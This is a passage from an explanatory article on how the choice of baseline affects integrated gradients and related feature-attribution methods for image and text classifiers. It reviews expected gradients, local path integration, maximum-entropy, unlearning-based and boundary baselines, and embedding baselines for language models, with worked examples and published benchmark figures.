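Calculated directly, this needs a full run of integrated gradients for every baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, found a shortcut. An integral over α from 0 to 1 is the average over an α drawn uniformly from that interval, and an integral weighted by p_D is the average over baselines drawn from D. The two integrals therefore merge into a single average:

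$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

This is expected gradients. To estimate it, a program draws k baselines, picks one random position on the line from each to the photograph, and computes one gradient there:

$$\hat\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{\,j}_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x'^{\,j} + \alpha^j(x - x'^{\,j})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

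The scores for each baseline satisfy completeness, so their averages sum to F(x) minus the average output over D. With training images as baselines, the heatmap shows which pixels make this photograph score higher for "goldfinch" than a typical photograph does.

Averaging doesn't always remove the blind spot. In a linear model, as with the black and white pair, it amounts to using the average image as the baseline, so a pixel of exactly average brightness scores zero. In a nonlinear model such a pixel can still earn credit. Suppose a one-pixel model detects mid-grey, with

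f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 0.5|,

which is 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 for black and white. From a grey baseline, a grey pixel scores 0. Averaged over uniform noise, it scores 1 minus the average output of 0.5, which is 0.5.

Expected gradients converges more slowly than integrated gradients. Integrated gradients places its points evenly on a single line, and its error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of steps. Expected gradients draws both the baseline and the position at random, so its error falls only with the square root of the number of draws. For example, for the model f(x) = x at x = 1, integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 is exact after one step. If expected gradients draws a baseline of 0 or 1 with equal probability, each draw gives a score of 1 or 0, and the average of 100 draws still misses the true value of 0.5 by about 0.05. Sturmfels and colleagues saw the slower convergence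 on photographs, using 500 draws. They leave it to the reader to decide whether avoiding colour blindness justifies the slower convergence.

Erion and colleagues could tolerate very noisy estimates because they used attributions during training. They added a penalty to the training objective, for instance on large differences between neighbouring pixels' scores, so that the network would learn to have smoother attributions. One draw per training step was enough, since the errors average out over thousands of steps, and every training image serves as a baseline over one pass through the data. This adds one gradient calculation per training step, whereas integrated gradients would add one for every point on its path. Larger samples take much more time and memory. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) measured 1.12 seconds per step and 14.57 GB of memory when training a ResNet-50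 with 32 baselines, compared with 0.0086 seconds and 4.21 GB for the paper's own method.

Erion and colleagues also tested the quality of the scores on synthetic data with correlated features. In 18 tests, they kept or removed the highest-scored features and filled the gaps in three different ways. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients in 17 of them. The tests are variations of one procedure, so this is weaker evidence than 17 wins in 18 independent tests, which would happen by luck about seven times in 100,000 if each were a coin toss. Most of the margins were also small, around 2%, such as 3.73 against 3.67. The result favours averaging but is little evidence about photographs.

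### The link to SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is an older method for cleaning up heatmaps. It adds Gaussian noise to the photograph many times, computes a heatmap for each noisy copy, and averages them. Sturmfels and colleagues noticed that expected gradients with Gaussian baselines does almost the same. If the baseline is x′ = x + ε, where ε is the noise, then x − x′ = −ε, and the point at position α on the line is x + (1 − α)ε. Each draw therefore contributes

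$$-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

(The article leaves out the minus sign, which makes no difference to its heatmaps because they show absolute values.) The version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input averages

$$(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}$$

Expected gradients takes the gradient at a random point on the line between the noisy copy and the photograph, while SmoothGrad always takes it at the noisy copy, where α = 0. SmoothGrad also multiplies the gradient by the noisy pixel value, while expected gradients multiplies it by only the noise.

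Although the formulas are similar, their different multipliers can produce very different scores. In a linear model, the gradient for pixel i is always its weight wᵢ. SmoothGrad multiplied by the input therefore gives wᵢxᵢ, the score from an all-zero baseline, so a pixel with value 0 gets a score of zero. Expected gradients gives every pixel a score of zero, because the noise averages to zero and the model's average output over the noisy copies equals its output for the photograph. With Gaussian baselines, expected gradients therefore measures only how the network departs from linearity near the photograph.

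Sturmfels and colleagues use the link to suggest why SmoothGrad heatmaps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph usually have nearly the same value, so a network can use one without the others. Independent noise breaks this correlation, and the credit may then spread over the whole group. This explanation is plausible, but averaging many irregular gradients would smooth a heatmap even if the credit did not spread this way.

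### Does expected gradients overrate the background?

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, accept that expected gradients helps with dark objects but argue that it often gives too much credit to irrelevant background. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps. The formula may explain the problem. A random training image usually shows a different scene, so the background pixels change along the path as much as the object does, and they receive scores wherever the network responds to that change.

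Their second objection concerns every method that integrates from a distant baseline. Their example is a function made of linear pieces:

- F = x₁ + 3x₂ if both features are at most 1
- F = 3x₁ + x₂ if both are above 1
- F = 0 otherwise

The points (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) lie in the same linear piece, where x₁ has three times the weight of x₂. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the first point and (10, 6) at the second, so the ranking reverses. Yang and colleagues call this misleading. They want attributions to satisfy Srinivas and Fleuret's weak dependence, which means they depend only on which linear piece contains the input. With a baseline inside the same piece, the ratio is 3 to 1 at both points.

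The first result is defensible, though. The output rises by 3 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1 and by another 0.5 as it goes from 1 to 1.5, so a comparison with zero should give 3.5. Using only the local piece would also bring saturation back, because an input on a flat piece would always score zero. Yang and colleagues recognise this danger and argue that a large enough set of nearby images will still differ from the input in most pixels.

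Their remedy, local path integration, draws its baselines from real images that the network treats in a similar way to the input:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the class scores for each.
2. Sort these lists of scores into clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points. They used nine clusters for the network VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34.
3. Divide each cluster into smaller ones, and keep the image nearest the centre of each as a representative, weighted by the share of images it stands for.
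4. For a new photograph, find its cluster and compute expected gradients with that cluster's representatives as baselines.

Only the last step has to be repeated for each photograph. The neighbourhoods are broad, since nine clusters for 1,000 classes average more than 100 classes each. A path between two images in the same neighbourhood will normally cross many linear pieces, so the method follows the idea of weak dependence without strictly satisfying it.

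Yang and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, allowing 20 gradient calculations for each. The insertion and deletion scores measure the network's output as a program restores or removes pixels, starting with the highest-scored. A good method has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
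|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Averaging over real images improved the results on every measure, and drawing those images from near the input improved them further, though hardly at all for deletion. On ResNet-34, local path integration with five draws beat expected gradients with 20. The gap narrowed as expected gradients used more draws, which Yang and colleagues attributed to larger samples containing more images near the input.

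These gains don't settle whether the attribution to the background was correct, because a network may use the background. Sturmfels and colleagues built such a case with handwritten digits. They set the brightness of the top left corner of each image according to the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9, and trained a network that reached over 99% accuracy. Removing the corner showed that the network relied on it heavily, and expected gradients with training images as baselines highlighted it. A simple edge detector neatly outlined the digit, which looks like a better explanation but is wrong. A black baseline would also fail here, because it would give the corner of every 0 a score of exactly zero.

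Local baselines also change what the scores explain, because the scores now sum to the output for the photograph minus the average output for similar images. If a killer whale is compared mainly with other sea animals, water appears in the baselines too and tends to drop out of the heatmap. This is useful for finding out why the network chose "killer whale" over "grey whale", but baselines from the whole training set are better for checking whether it identifies whales by the water.

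### How much the choice matters

Two 2026 papers that introduced new methods also measured the effect of the baseline, and their results seem at first to disagree. Kim and colleagues tried three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs with ResNet18, a small convolutional network. Their method, spectral integrated gradients, replaces the straight line with a path that adds the coarse structure of the picture first and the fine detail last. They compared it with plain integrated gradients and with guided integrated gradients, which moves the pixels with the smallest gradients first. They used Yang and colleagues' DiffID metric, which subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better.

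| Method | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Plain integrated gradients scored nearly twice as high with a blurred baseline as with a zero baseline, a large effect by the standards of the field. In the paper's main comparison on the same network, ten attribution methods score between 0.104 and 0.342, and plain integrated gradients with a blurred baseline would come third. The new path scores 0.189 higher than the straight line with a zero baseline, but only 0.010 higher with a blurred one. With the mean colour as the baseline, guided integrated gradients scores higher than both.

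Kim and colleagues call the zero baseline a black image, but their published code fills it with zeros in the classifier's input format, so it would be grey if the photographs had already been normalised. DiffID, as Yang and colleagues define it, replaces removed pixels with the mean colour, which may favour a baseline of that colour.

In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tried twelve baselines on two networks, the convolutional ResNet101 and the transformer EVA-02. The baselines were black, white, a random colour, the mean and median colours, blur, two kinds of noise and four ways of scrambling the photograph. The single-colour baselines gave much the same results as black, with insertion and deletion scores within 0.7% of the group's average on EVA-02 and within 4% on ResNet101. Blur did slightly worse than black on both scores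 for both networks.

The results don't contradict each other, because Myana and colleagues varied the baseline only for their own method, which uses it differently. At each step along the path, the method takes the change in the network's output and divides it among the pixels with the weights

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}$$

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i and τ is a setting that evens out the weights, usually 3. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is gone. The baseline determines where the path starts and how much output there is to distribute, but a pixel that matches it can still score. For x₁(1 − x₂) at (1, 0) with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the dark pixel 0, and this method gives it about 0.44.

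The drawback of that robustness is that a pixel with a gradient of zero still has a positive weight, since exp(0) = 1. If the function had a third pixel that had no effect on its output, that pixel would score about 0.28, which breaks one of the axioms behind integrated gradients. When the squared gradients are small compared with τ, all the weights are nearly equal, so the method spreads credit almost evenly and its scores change little with the baseline or anything else.

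Even for this method, baselines that were not a single colour had large effects, which varied by network. Myana and colleagues measured how well the heatmap overlapped with the outlined object. On EVA-02, uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31% compared with black, and Gaussian noise by three quarters. On ResNet101, uniform noise gave the best overlap of all twelve baselines, and Gaussian noise made almost no difference. A random colour was harmless on EVA-02, but on ResNet101 it made the heatmaps about 100 times more sensitive to small changes in the photograph.

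Myana and colleagues used a black baseline for most of the methods in their main comparison, and argue that their ranking holds because the methods share one baseline. The figures from Kim and colleagues count against that argument, because black suits some methods much better than others. With a shared black baseline, plain integrated gradients can fall far behind a method that it would almost match with a blurred baseline.

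## Inputs on which the model is undecided

Tan looks for the input that makes the model's class probabilities as even as possible, and he measures evenness by entropy. If a classifier gives probabilities p₁, …, p_C to C classes, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log C, when every class has 1/C. With two classes, a prediction of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split has 0.69. The maximum-entropy baseline is

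$$x' = \arg\max_x\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f(x))\big)$$

where f(x) is the list of raw class scores, called logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

If the model spreads its prediction evenly over 1,000 classes, each class gets a probability of 0.001, so this baseline also meets Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that the output be near zero. With only two classes, each gets 0.5, so the attributions for a prediction of 0.9 sum to 0.4 and an analyst cannot read them as shares of the whole prediction.

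### The maximum-entropy baseline

Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the entropy fastest. One search per model is enough, because the baseline doesn't depend on the photograph or the class. He also tests a simpler version in which all pixels share one value.

Tan first built small data sets in which he knew which features determined the label. He trained a two-layer network on each, tried every single-value baseline in the valid range, and compared the attributions with the known answer. The attribution error was lowest at roughly the value where the entropy was highest.

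Nobody knows the correct attribution for a handwritten digit, so on MNIST he used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods instead. For 100 digits per network, he looked for the single-value baseline whose heatmap best matched the vote. In two networks, the best value nearly coincided with the entropy peak, which was close to zero. This may explain why a zero baseline often works. In two others, the peak was further from zero, and the best values shifted towards it but did not coincide with it. The experiment measures agreement with a consensus that may be wrong and that includes integrated gradients itself.

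Tan then scored the baselines with his own variant of the deletion test. It replaces the pixels that have positive attributions with those of the maximum-entropy baseline and measures how much the entropy of the prediction rises, with a larger rise counting as a better score.

| Baseline | Fully connected network, MNIST | Convolutional network, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy, free pixels | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
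| Maximum entropy, single value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Blurred copy | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| No baseline (random heatmap) | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The free-pixel version clearly leads only on the fully connected network. On ResNet18, which sorted small colour photographs into ten classes, Gaussian noise did slightly better, and even a random heatmap scored 0.322. The test also favours Tan's proposal, because the baseline and the test use the same replacement image and the same measure of information. He defends the replacement by arguing that no other input contains less information, but this is true only if one accepts entropy as the measure.

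### Matching a network that has unlearned the photograph

In *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025) compute a new baseline for every photograph. They argue that a fixed type of baseline hides any property it shares with the photograph. In their examples from ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately degraded photographs, a blurred baseline failed on blurred photographs, and a noisy baseline gave irregular scores on noisy ones.

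Their method, UNI, borrows from machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples from a network. It has four steps:

1. Change the network's weights θ by one step of length 1 in the direction that most increases its error on the photograph x. Call the new weights θ̂.
2. Run the altered network on the photograph and record its class probabilities.
3. Go back to the original network and search for a small change δ to the photograph that makes it give those same probabilities. The search takes ten gradient steps and rescales δ to a length of 0.25 after each.
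4. Use x + δ as the baseline for integrated gradients in the original network, with 15 steps along the path.

The third step minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\big)$$

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Unlike Tan, Choi and colleagues don't aim for an even prediction. Their target is whatever the network predicts after it has stopped recognising the photograph, and that prediction may still favour some classes.

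The tests of UNI covered six ImageNet networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNet-v2-small, ConvNeXt-Tiny, VGG-16 and the transformers ViT-B-16 and Swin-Tiny. Across 10,000 photographs, UNI's insertion scores (higher is better) ranged from 0.56 to 0.71, against 0.21 to 0.38 for plain integrated gradients. Its deletion scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, against 0.10 to 0.26. Adversarial gradient integration, a rival method, scored slightly better than UNI on deletion for two of the networks.

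Choi and colleagues also altered photographs slightly to disrupt the heatmap without changing the predicted class. Between 35% and 41% of UNI's 1,000 highest-scored pixels stayed in the top 1,000, compared with 15% to 26% for integrated gradients. The paper's robustness figures for ResNet-18 match those for Swin-Tiny on every method, which looks like a copying error, so the results may come from only five networks.

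### A reference among predictions

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) keep Tan's even prediction but don't search for a baseline image in advance. They fix the reference as the probability distribution q* = (1/C, …, 1/C) and plan a path to it from p(x), the network's prediction for the photograph. They then change the photograph step by step so that the network's prediction follows this path.

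The route is the shortest one under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard way of measuring distance between probability distributions. If one takes the square root of every probability, each distribution becomes a point on a sphere of radius 1, because the squares sum to 1. The shortest route is then an arc of a great circle:

$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{p(x)} + \frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\sqrt{q^*}, \qquad \cos\theta = \sum_c \sqrt{p_c(x)\,q^*_c}$$

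Squaring the entries of s(α) gives the planned prediction at position α. Halfway between an even split and a two-class prediction of 90% and 10%, the planned prediction is about 72% and 28%, whereas plain averaging would give 70% and 30%.

At each step, the method searches for a change to the image that brings the prediction closer to the next planned point. It limits how much the prediction and the pixels can change in one step, and it penalises rough, speckled changes. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient of the class's logit and adds up the products over all steps. The final image serves as the baseline, and the scores sum to the photograph's logit minus the baseline's logit.

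The final prediction is often far from uniform. Martino and Tschiatschek measured its divergence from the uniform distribution, which can be at most log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for 1,000 classes. With no cap on pixel changes, the divergence averaged 0.15 for ResNet-18 but 2.4 for ResNet-50. A divergence of 2.4 corresponds to an even spread over about 90 of the 1,000 classes. The cap, which they use in their main tests, tended to increase the divergence but made the sum along the path more accurate.

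The FRInGe paper compares its method with ten others on 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six convolutional networks: four ResNets, Inception-v3 and VGG-19. FRInGe's clearest gains were on a magnitude-aligned insertion score, which checks whether the share of attribution restored matches the share of the network's confidence that has returned. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks.

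| Network and method | Magnitude-aligned insertion | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| ResNet-18, blur integrated gradients | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| Inception-v3, FRInGe | 0.761 | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| Inception-v3, integrated gradients | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.271 |
| Inception-v3, blur integrated gradients | 0.735 | 0.758 | 0.174 |

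Blur integrated gradients scored best on ordinary insertion and deletion. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that it has an advantage because the tests replace pixels with blurred ones. The two researchers also tuned FRInGe on some of the photographs used for the comparison. FRInGe takes 44 to 319 seconds per photograph on an Nvidia H100 processor, 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps. FRInGe-B, a variant that needs less computation, treats all classes except the explained one as a single class. It did better than the full method on ordinary insertion and deletion for five of the six networks.

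### Many inputs with the same output

Requiring an undecided prediction doesn't narrow the choice to a single baseline. Equal probabilities across 1,000 classes impose 999 conditions, but a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values to adjust. Even if each condition removes one degree of freedom, 149,529 remain.

The choice among these inputs can reverse an explanation. Take a two-class model with the logit

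z = 3x₁ + x₂ − 4,

where z = 0 means a probability of 50%. At the input (1, 3), the logit is 2 and the probability is 88%. Because the model is linear, each feature's attribution to the logit is its weight times its distance from the baseline.

| Baseline | Probability at the baseline | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 50% | 0 | 2 |
| (2, −2) | 50% | −3 | 5 |
| (0.4, 2.8) | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

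All three baselines have maximum entropy, and Tan's procedure would keep whichever one gradient ascent reached. Choi and colleagues narrow the choice by staying close to the photograph and matching the probabilities of all classes. In their example, a model made of three overlapping bell curves, four points matched the unlearned confidence in the target class. Two of those were within the distance limit, and only one of the two matched on all three curves. Martino and Tschiatschek also start from the photograph, so the path their search takes and its step rules determine where it ends.

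According to *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025), the baseline for a two-class model should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 50%. It should also resemble the training data. Among the points that meet both conditions, it should be the one closest to the input. In the example above, the closest boundary point is (0.4, 2.8).

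The reason for choosing the closest boundary point as the baseline is that a path from a distant one may cross the boundary again on the way to the input. Gradients from an unrelated part of the boundary then enter the sum and can change the signs of the scores. If the baseline is actually the closest boundary point, the straight line to the input can't cross the boundary again, because that crossing would be closer to the input.

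Their search, called informed baseline search, works as follows:

1. Start at the input and compute the model's probability there.
2. Pick a random training example from the class that the model currently considers less likely.
3. Move towards that example by a fraction of the distance equal to the gap between the probability and 0.5. At 98%, this is 48% of the way. An optional factor shrinks later moves to prevent the search from going in circles.
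4. Repeat until the probability is close enough to 0.5.
5. Run the search many times to collect boundary points, then choose the one closest to the input.

Moving towards training examples leads the search to the part of the boundary that lies among the data. Morasso and colleagues prove that the moves don't shrink to zero before the probability reaches 0.5, but the search can still stall before that point if the optional factor shrinks them too quickly.

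They also recommend reading the two factors of integrated gradients separately. These are the distance between input and baseline, which they call Delta, and the average gradient along the path, which they call the cumulated gradients. Suppose a model predicts Alzheimer's disease from the volume of the hippocampus, which shrinks in that disease. A patient's volume is 0.5 below the baseline and the average gradient is −2, so the attribution is (−0.5) × (−2) = +1. The score shows only that the feature pushed the prediction towards disease. The negative gradient means that a larger hippocampus would lower the prediction, and the negative distance means that this patient's hippocampus is smaller than the baseline's.

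The split is useful with any baseline, but it is essential when the baseline is the closest boundary point. For a linear model, the distance to that point along each feature is proportional to the feature's weight, so the attribution is proportional to the weight squared. Every score is therefore positive. In the example, x₁ gets 3² = 9 times the score of x₂ at every input. The scores do not depend on how large each feature is, which was the original complaint against the plain gradient. UNI has a similar weakness because it also follows gradients a short distance from the input.

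Morasso and colleagues tested the search only on synthetic data, using three datasets with two or three features and one of 2,500 simulated brain images. On the two-feature data, the points it found lay on the boundary computed exactly by the program SplineCAM. On real photographs the rules could conflict, because the shortest way to the boundary may be a tiny, unnatural change.

Another option is to keep several baselines and use the model's output to weight them. Expected gradients weights all its baselines equally. *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) samples 5 to 10 baselines and computes a heatmap from each. For each heatmap, it counts how many of the highest-scored pixels must be masked to halve the model's output, and weights the baseline in proportion to the inverse of that count. If three baselines need 100, 200 and 400 pixels,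 their weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The weighted scores sum to the model's output on the input minus the weighted average of its outputs on the baselines. The method finds the count by binary search, though the published pseudocode swaps the two search directions, presumably by mistake.

On six image networks, this weighting lowered the deletion score by 24% to 35% compared with expected gradients, including from 0.045 to 0.029 on ResNet50. This improvement is partly due to the method's design, because the fitness score is itself a small deletion test. The overlap between the heatmap and the outlined object is a more independent check, and it rose on all six networks, including from 0.390 to 0.447 on ResNet50. Tran and colleagues report a 15% gain in overlap for VGG19, but their figures of 0.427 and 0.457 give 7%. They also prove that weighting makes the scores more stable, but only by assuming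 that a baseline's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its attributions.

### Undecided inputs that are not empty

A prediction can also be even because strong evidence for different classes cancels out. Suppose a model has the logit x₁ − x₂. The inputs (0, 0) and (5, 5) both give 50%, so entropy can't distinguish them, although (5, 5) has strong evidence for both classes. They still give different attributions when used as baselines for the input (5, 0). The whole logit of 5 is attributed to the presence of x₁ with the baseline (0, 0), and to the absence of x₂ with (5, 5).

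In a real network, the cancelling evidence may be invisible to people, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned with their perturbed image of a microscope. Choi and colleagues compared photographs with their UNI baselines using LPIPS, which scores how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical. The average scores were only 0.014 to 0.025 in one version of LPIPS and lower still in another, yet the network's confidence fell by 70% to 95%. A change of length 0.25 spread over 150,528 values averages about 0.0006 per value, while neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary image file differ by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1.

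Choi and colleagues reply that the search removes the features the network uses and adds no assumptions of its own about colour or texture. But the baseline differs so little from the photograph that a whale is still plainly visible in it. The search has removed the network's response to the whale, and the heatmap shows where tiny changes suppressed that response. Because the search starts from the photograph itself, an object from another image, such as a microscope, can't leak into the heatmap, but the pattern of the perturbation can. Choi and colleagues found a similarly small difference in a preliminary test on language models, where replacing each vector in the baseline with the nearest real token gave back the original text.

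Martino and Tschiatschek penalize rough changes to guard against adversarial inputs. When they ran versions of FRInGe without the penalty, the entropy in one example rose substantially while the image stayed visually close to the original. On ResNet-18, removing the penalty lowered the magnitude-aligned score from 0.597 to 0.399 and the insertion score from 0.492 to 0.347, both below plain integrated gradients. For this network, aiming at an even prediction improved the heatmaps only when combined with the assumption that changes to an image should be smooth. That assumption may also favour FRInGe in the tests, which replace pixels with a blur that resembles smooth changes.

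Tan argues that a baseline obtained from a trained model reflects the correlations it learned between features. Gradient ascent doesn't guarantee this, because it only raises the entropy, and nothing in the objective keeps the image similar to the training data.

### Even odds or the average prediction

Even if an analyst could find an empty input for which the model predicts 50%, that may be the wrong reference. Hentschel (self-published, June 2026) instead uses the model's average prediction as the neutral point. This average differs most from 50% when one class is rare.

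Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a model whose average prediction is also 10% gives one patient a 30% risk. On the logit scale, a probability p becomes log(p/(1 − p)), so 30% is −0.85, 50% is 0 and 10% is −2.20. By completeness, the patient's attributions sum to the logit of the prediction minus the logit of the baseline:

| Baseline prediction | Sum of the attributions | Question answered |
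|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.85 − 0 = −0.85 | Why is the risk lower than even odds? |
| 10% | −0.85 − (−2.20) = +1.35 | Why is the risk higher than average? |

The sign changes even though the patient and the model are the same. With the 50% baseline, the explanation on balance gives reasons why the patient is probably healthy. A doctor who has just learned that the risk is three times the average will usually want to know what raised it, and only the 10% baseline shows this. The 50% baseline suits other questions, such as why a model that chooses the more likely class predicted "healthy".

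An average prediction also depends on whether it is an average of probabilities or of logits. Suppose the model gives nine patients out of ten a risk of 2% and the tenth a risk of 82%. The average probability is 10%, but the average logit is −3.35, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%. Expected gradients applied to the logit, with these ten patients as baselines, would give the 30% patient attributions that sum to +2.50, instead of the +1.35 that a baseline prediction of 10% would give. An analyst who reports "the average prediction" as the baseline should state which average was used.

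The image experiments could hardly distinguish an even prediction from an average one. ImageNet's validation set has the same number of photographs in each of its 1,000 classes, so an accurate network's average prediction over it is close to even. For data with rare classes, Martino and Tschiatschek's framework, which allows non-uniform distributions, could use the class frequencies as its reference. The average prediction doesn't identify a single input either. In the model with the logit 3x₁ + x₂ − 4, every point on the line 3x₁ + x₂ = 1.80 gives a probability of 10%.

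## Zero, padding and mask embeddings as baselines for text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary that serves only as a label. If "good" is number 500 and "river" is number 501, no token lies between them, so a gradient with respect to the number would be meaningless. The model's first layer replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The output changes smoothly with these numbers, so gradient methods work on them. These methods score every number in each embedding and usually add up the scores within each token.

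The path from baseline to input is stranger for text than for images. Halving a photograph's brightness still produces a recognizable photograph, but a point halfway between two token embeddings generally doesn't correspond to any word. If integrated gradients uses 50 steps, it computes 49 of its gradients at such points, which the model never received in training.

Gradients can be erratic along the line from the baseline to the input. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) explained 100 news texts classified by BERT, a 2018 language model that reads a whole passage at once. They used a maximum-entropy baseline of the kind Tan recommends. The gradient was close to zero along most of the line and changed sharply at a few positions, which differed from text to text. With 100 steps, the sum of the scores came within 5% of its theoretical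 value for more than 60 texts, and with 1,000 steps it did so for 98. But some errors exceeded 700% even with 5,000 steps. Adding steps could also increase the error, because a finer grid can miss a narrow spike that a coarser one happened to hit. The errors fell on particular tokens, so they changed which words looked important. Makino and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps for each text until the error settles.

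### The zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero baseline for a network that predicts what type of answer a question asks for, such as a number, a date or a yes or no. They trained it on WikiTableQuestions, a collection of questions about tables. Most attributions matched hand-written rules for this task, such as "how many" indicating a numeric answer. The attributions also suggested a new rule, that "total number" indicates a numeric answer. They exposed a fault as well, because in "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" the network treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

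They also explained a translation network, using a baseline with every embedding set to zero except those of the sentence's start and end markers. The German "und" got most of its score from "and", and "morgen" from "morning". These results are sensible, but they were judged by eye, and the paper reports no other baseline for either network.

An all-zero embedding does not correspond to any word. Sundararajan and colleagues justify treating it as an absence of signal by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings of small norm (length), so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

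The argument depends on how the network was trained. Training changes a word's embedding only to the extent that the word affects the error, so the embedding of a word that never matters stays near its random starting value. That embedding ends up short if the starting values were small, or if the training procedure also steadily shrinks all the network's weights, as many do. Otherwise, it can stay long.

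De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, doubt that zero suits word embeddings at all. They object that replacing a token with zeros assumes that the zero vector carries no information. Their own method, DiffMask, trains a small network to decide which tokens the model can do without, and replaces token i with

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i\, x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

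where zᵢ is 1 for a token that stays and 0 for one that goes. The replacement b is a vector that they learn at the same time, by dropping as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output nearly unchanged.

De Cao and colleagues give little evidence against the zero baseline. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", integrated gradients produced scores scattered over the passage without a clear pattern, and they "speculate" that the zero baseline was the main cause. The integration path could equally be the cause, and a heatmap from a second baseline would have helped to distinguish between them.

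The design of newer networks gives a firmer reason for doubt. Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all current language models, contain normalisation steps that rescale each token's vector to a standard size. Shrinking a vector before such a step changes almost nothing until the vector is nearly zero. A version with a single number is

$$f(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2 + 10^{-6}}}$$

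which is 0 at x = 0, 0.995 at x = 0.01 and almost exactly 1 at x = 1. Nearly the whole rise takes place in the first 1% of the path from zero. With 50 steps, the first gradient comes from x = 0.02, and the attribution is about 0.003 when it should be 1. The effect is weaker in a real transformer, which also carries the unnormalised vectors forward and may add information about position before normalising. Still, a token's length is a poor guide to its importance in such a network, and the argument from small norms loses much of its force.

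### Padding and mask tokens

Many language models have special tokens that seem like better baselines. Programs that process several texts at once use [PAD] to extend the shorter ones to the length of the longest. BERT also has [MASK], which replaced some of the words in its training texts so that the model could learn to predict them.

Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, recommends [MASK] as the baseline. Models normally ignore padding, so the [PAD] vector gets no useful training, and he argues that it could lie arbitrarily close to some words and far from others. Suppose a sentiment model's output is twice the first entry of a word's embedding, with "good" at (1, 0) and "dull" at (−1, 0). With a baseline of (0, 0), the two words get attributions of 2 and −2. If [PAD] were at (−0.9, 0) and used as the baseline, "good" would get 3.8 and "dull" only −0.2. "Dull" would get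 little attribution because it is close to the baseline, as happens to a black object in an image when the baseline is black.

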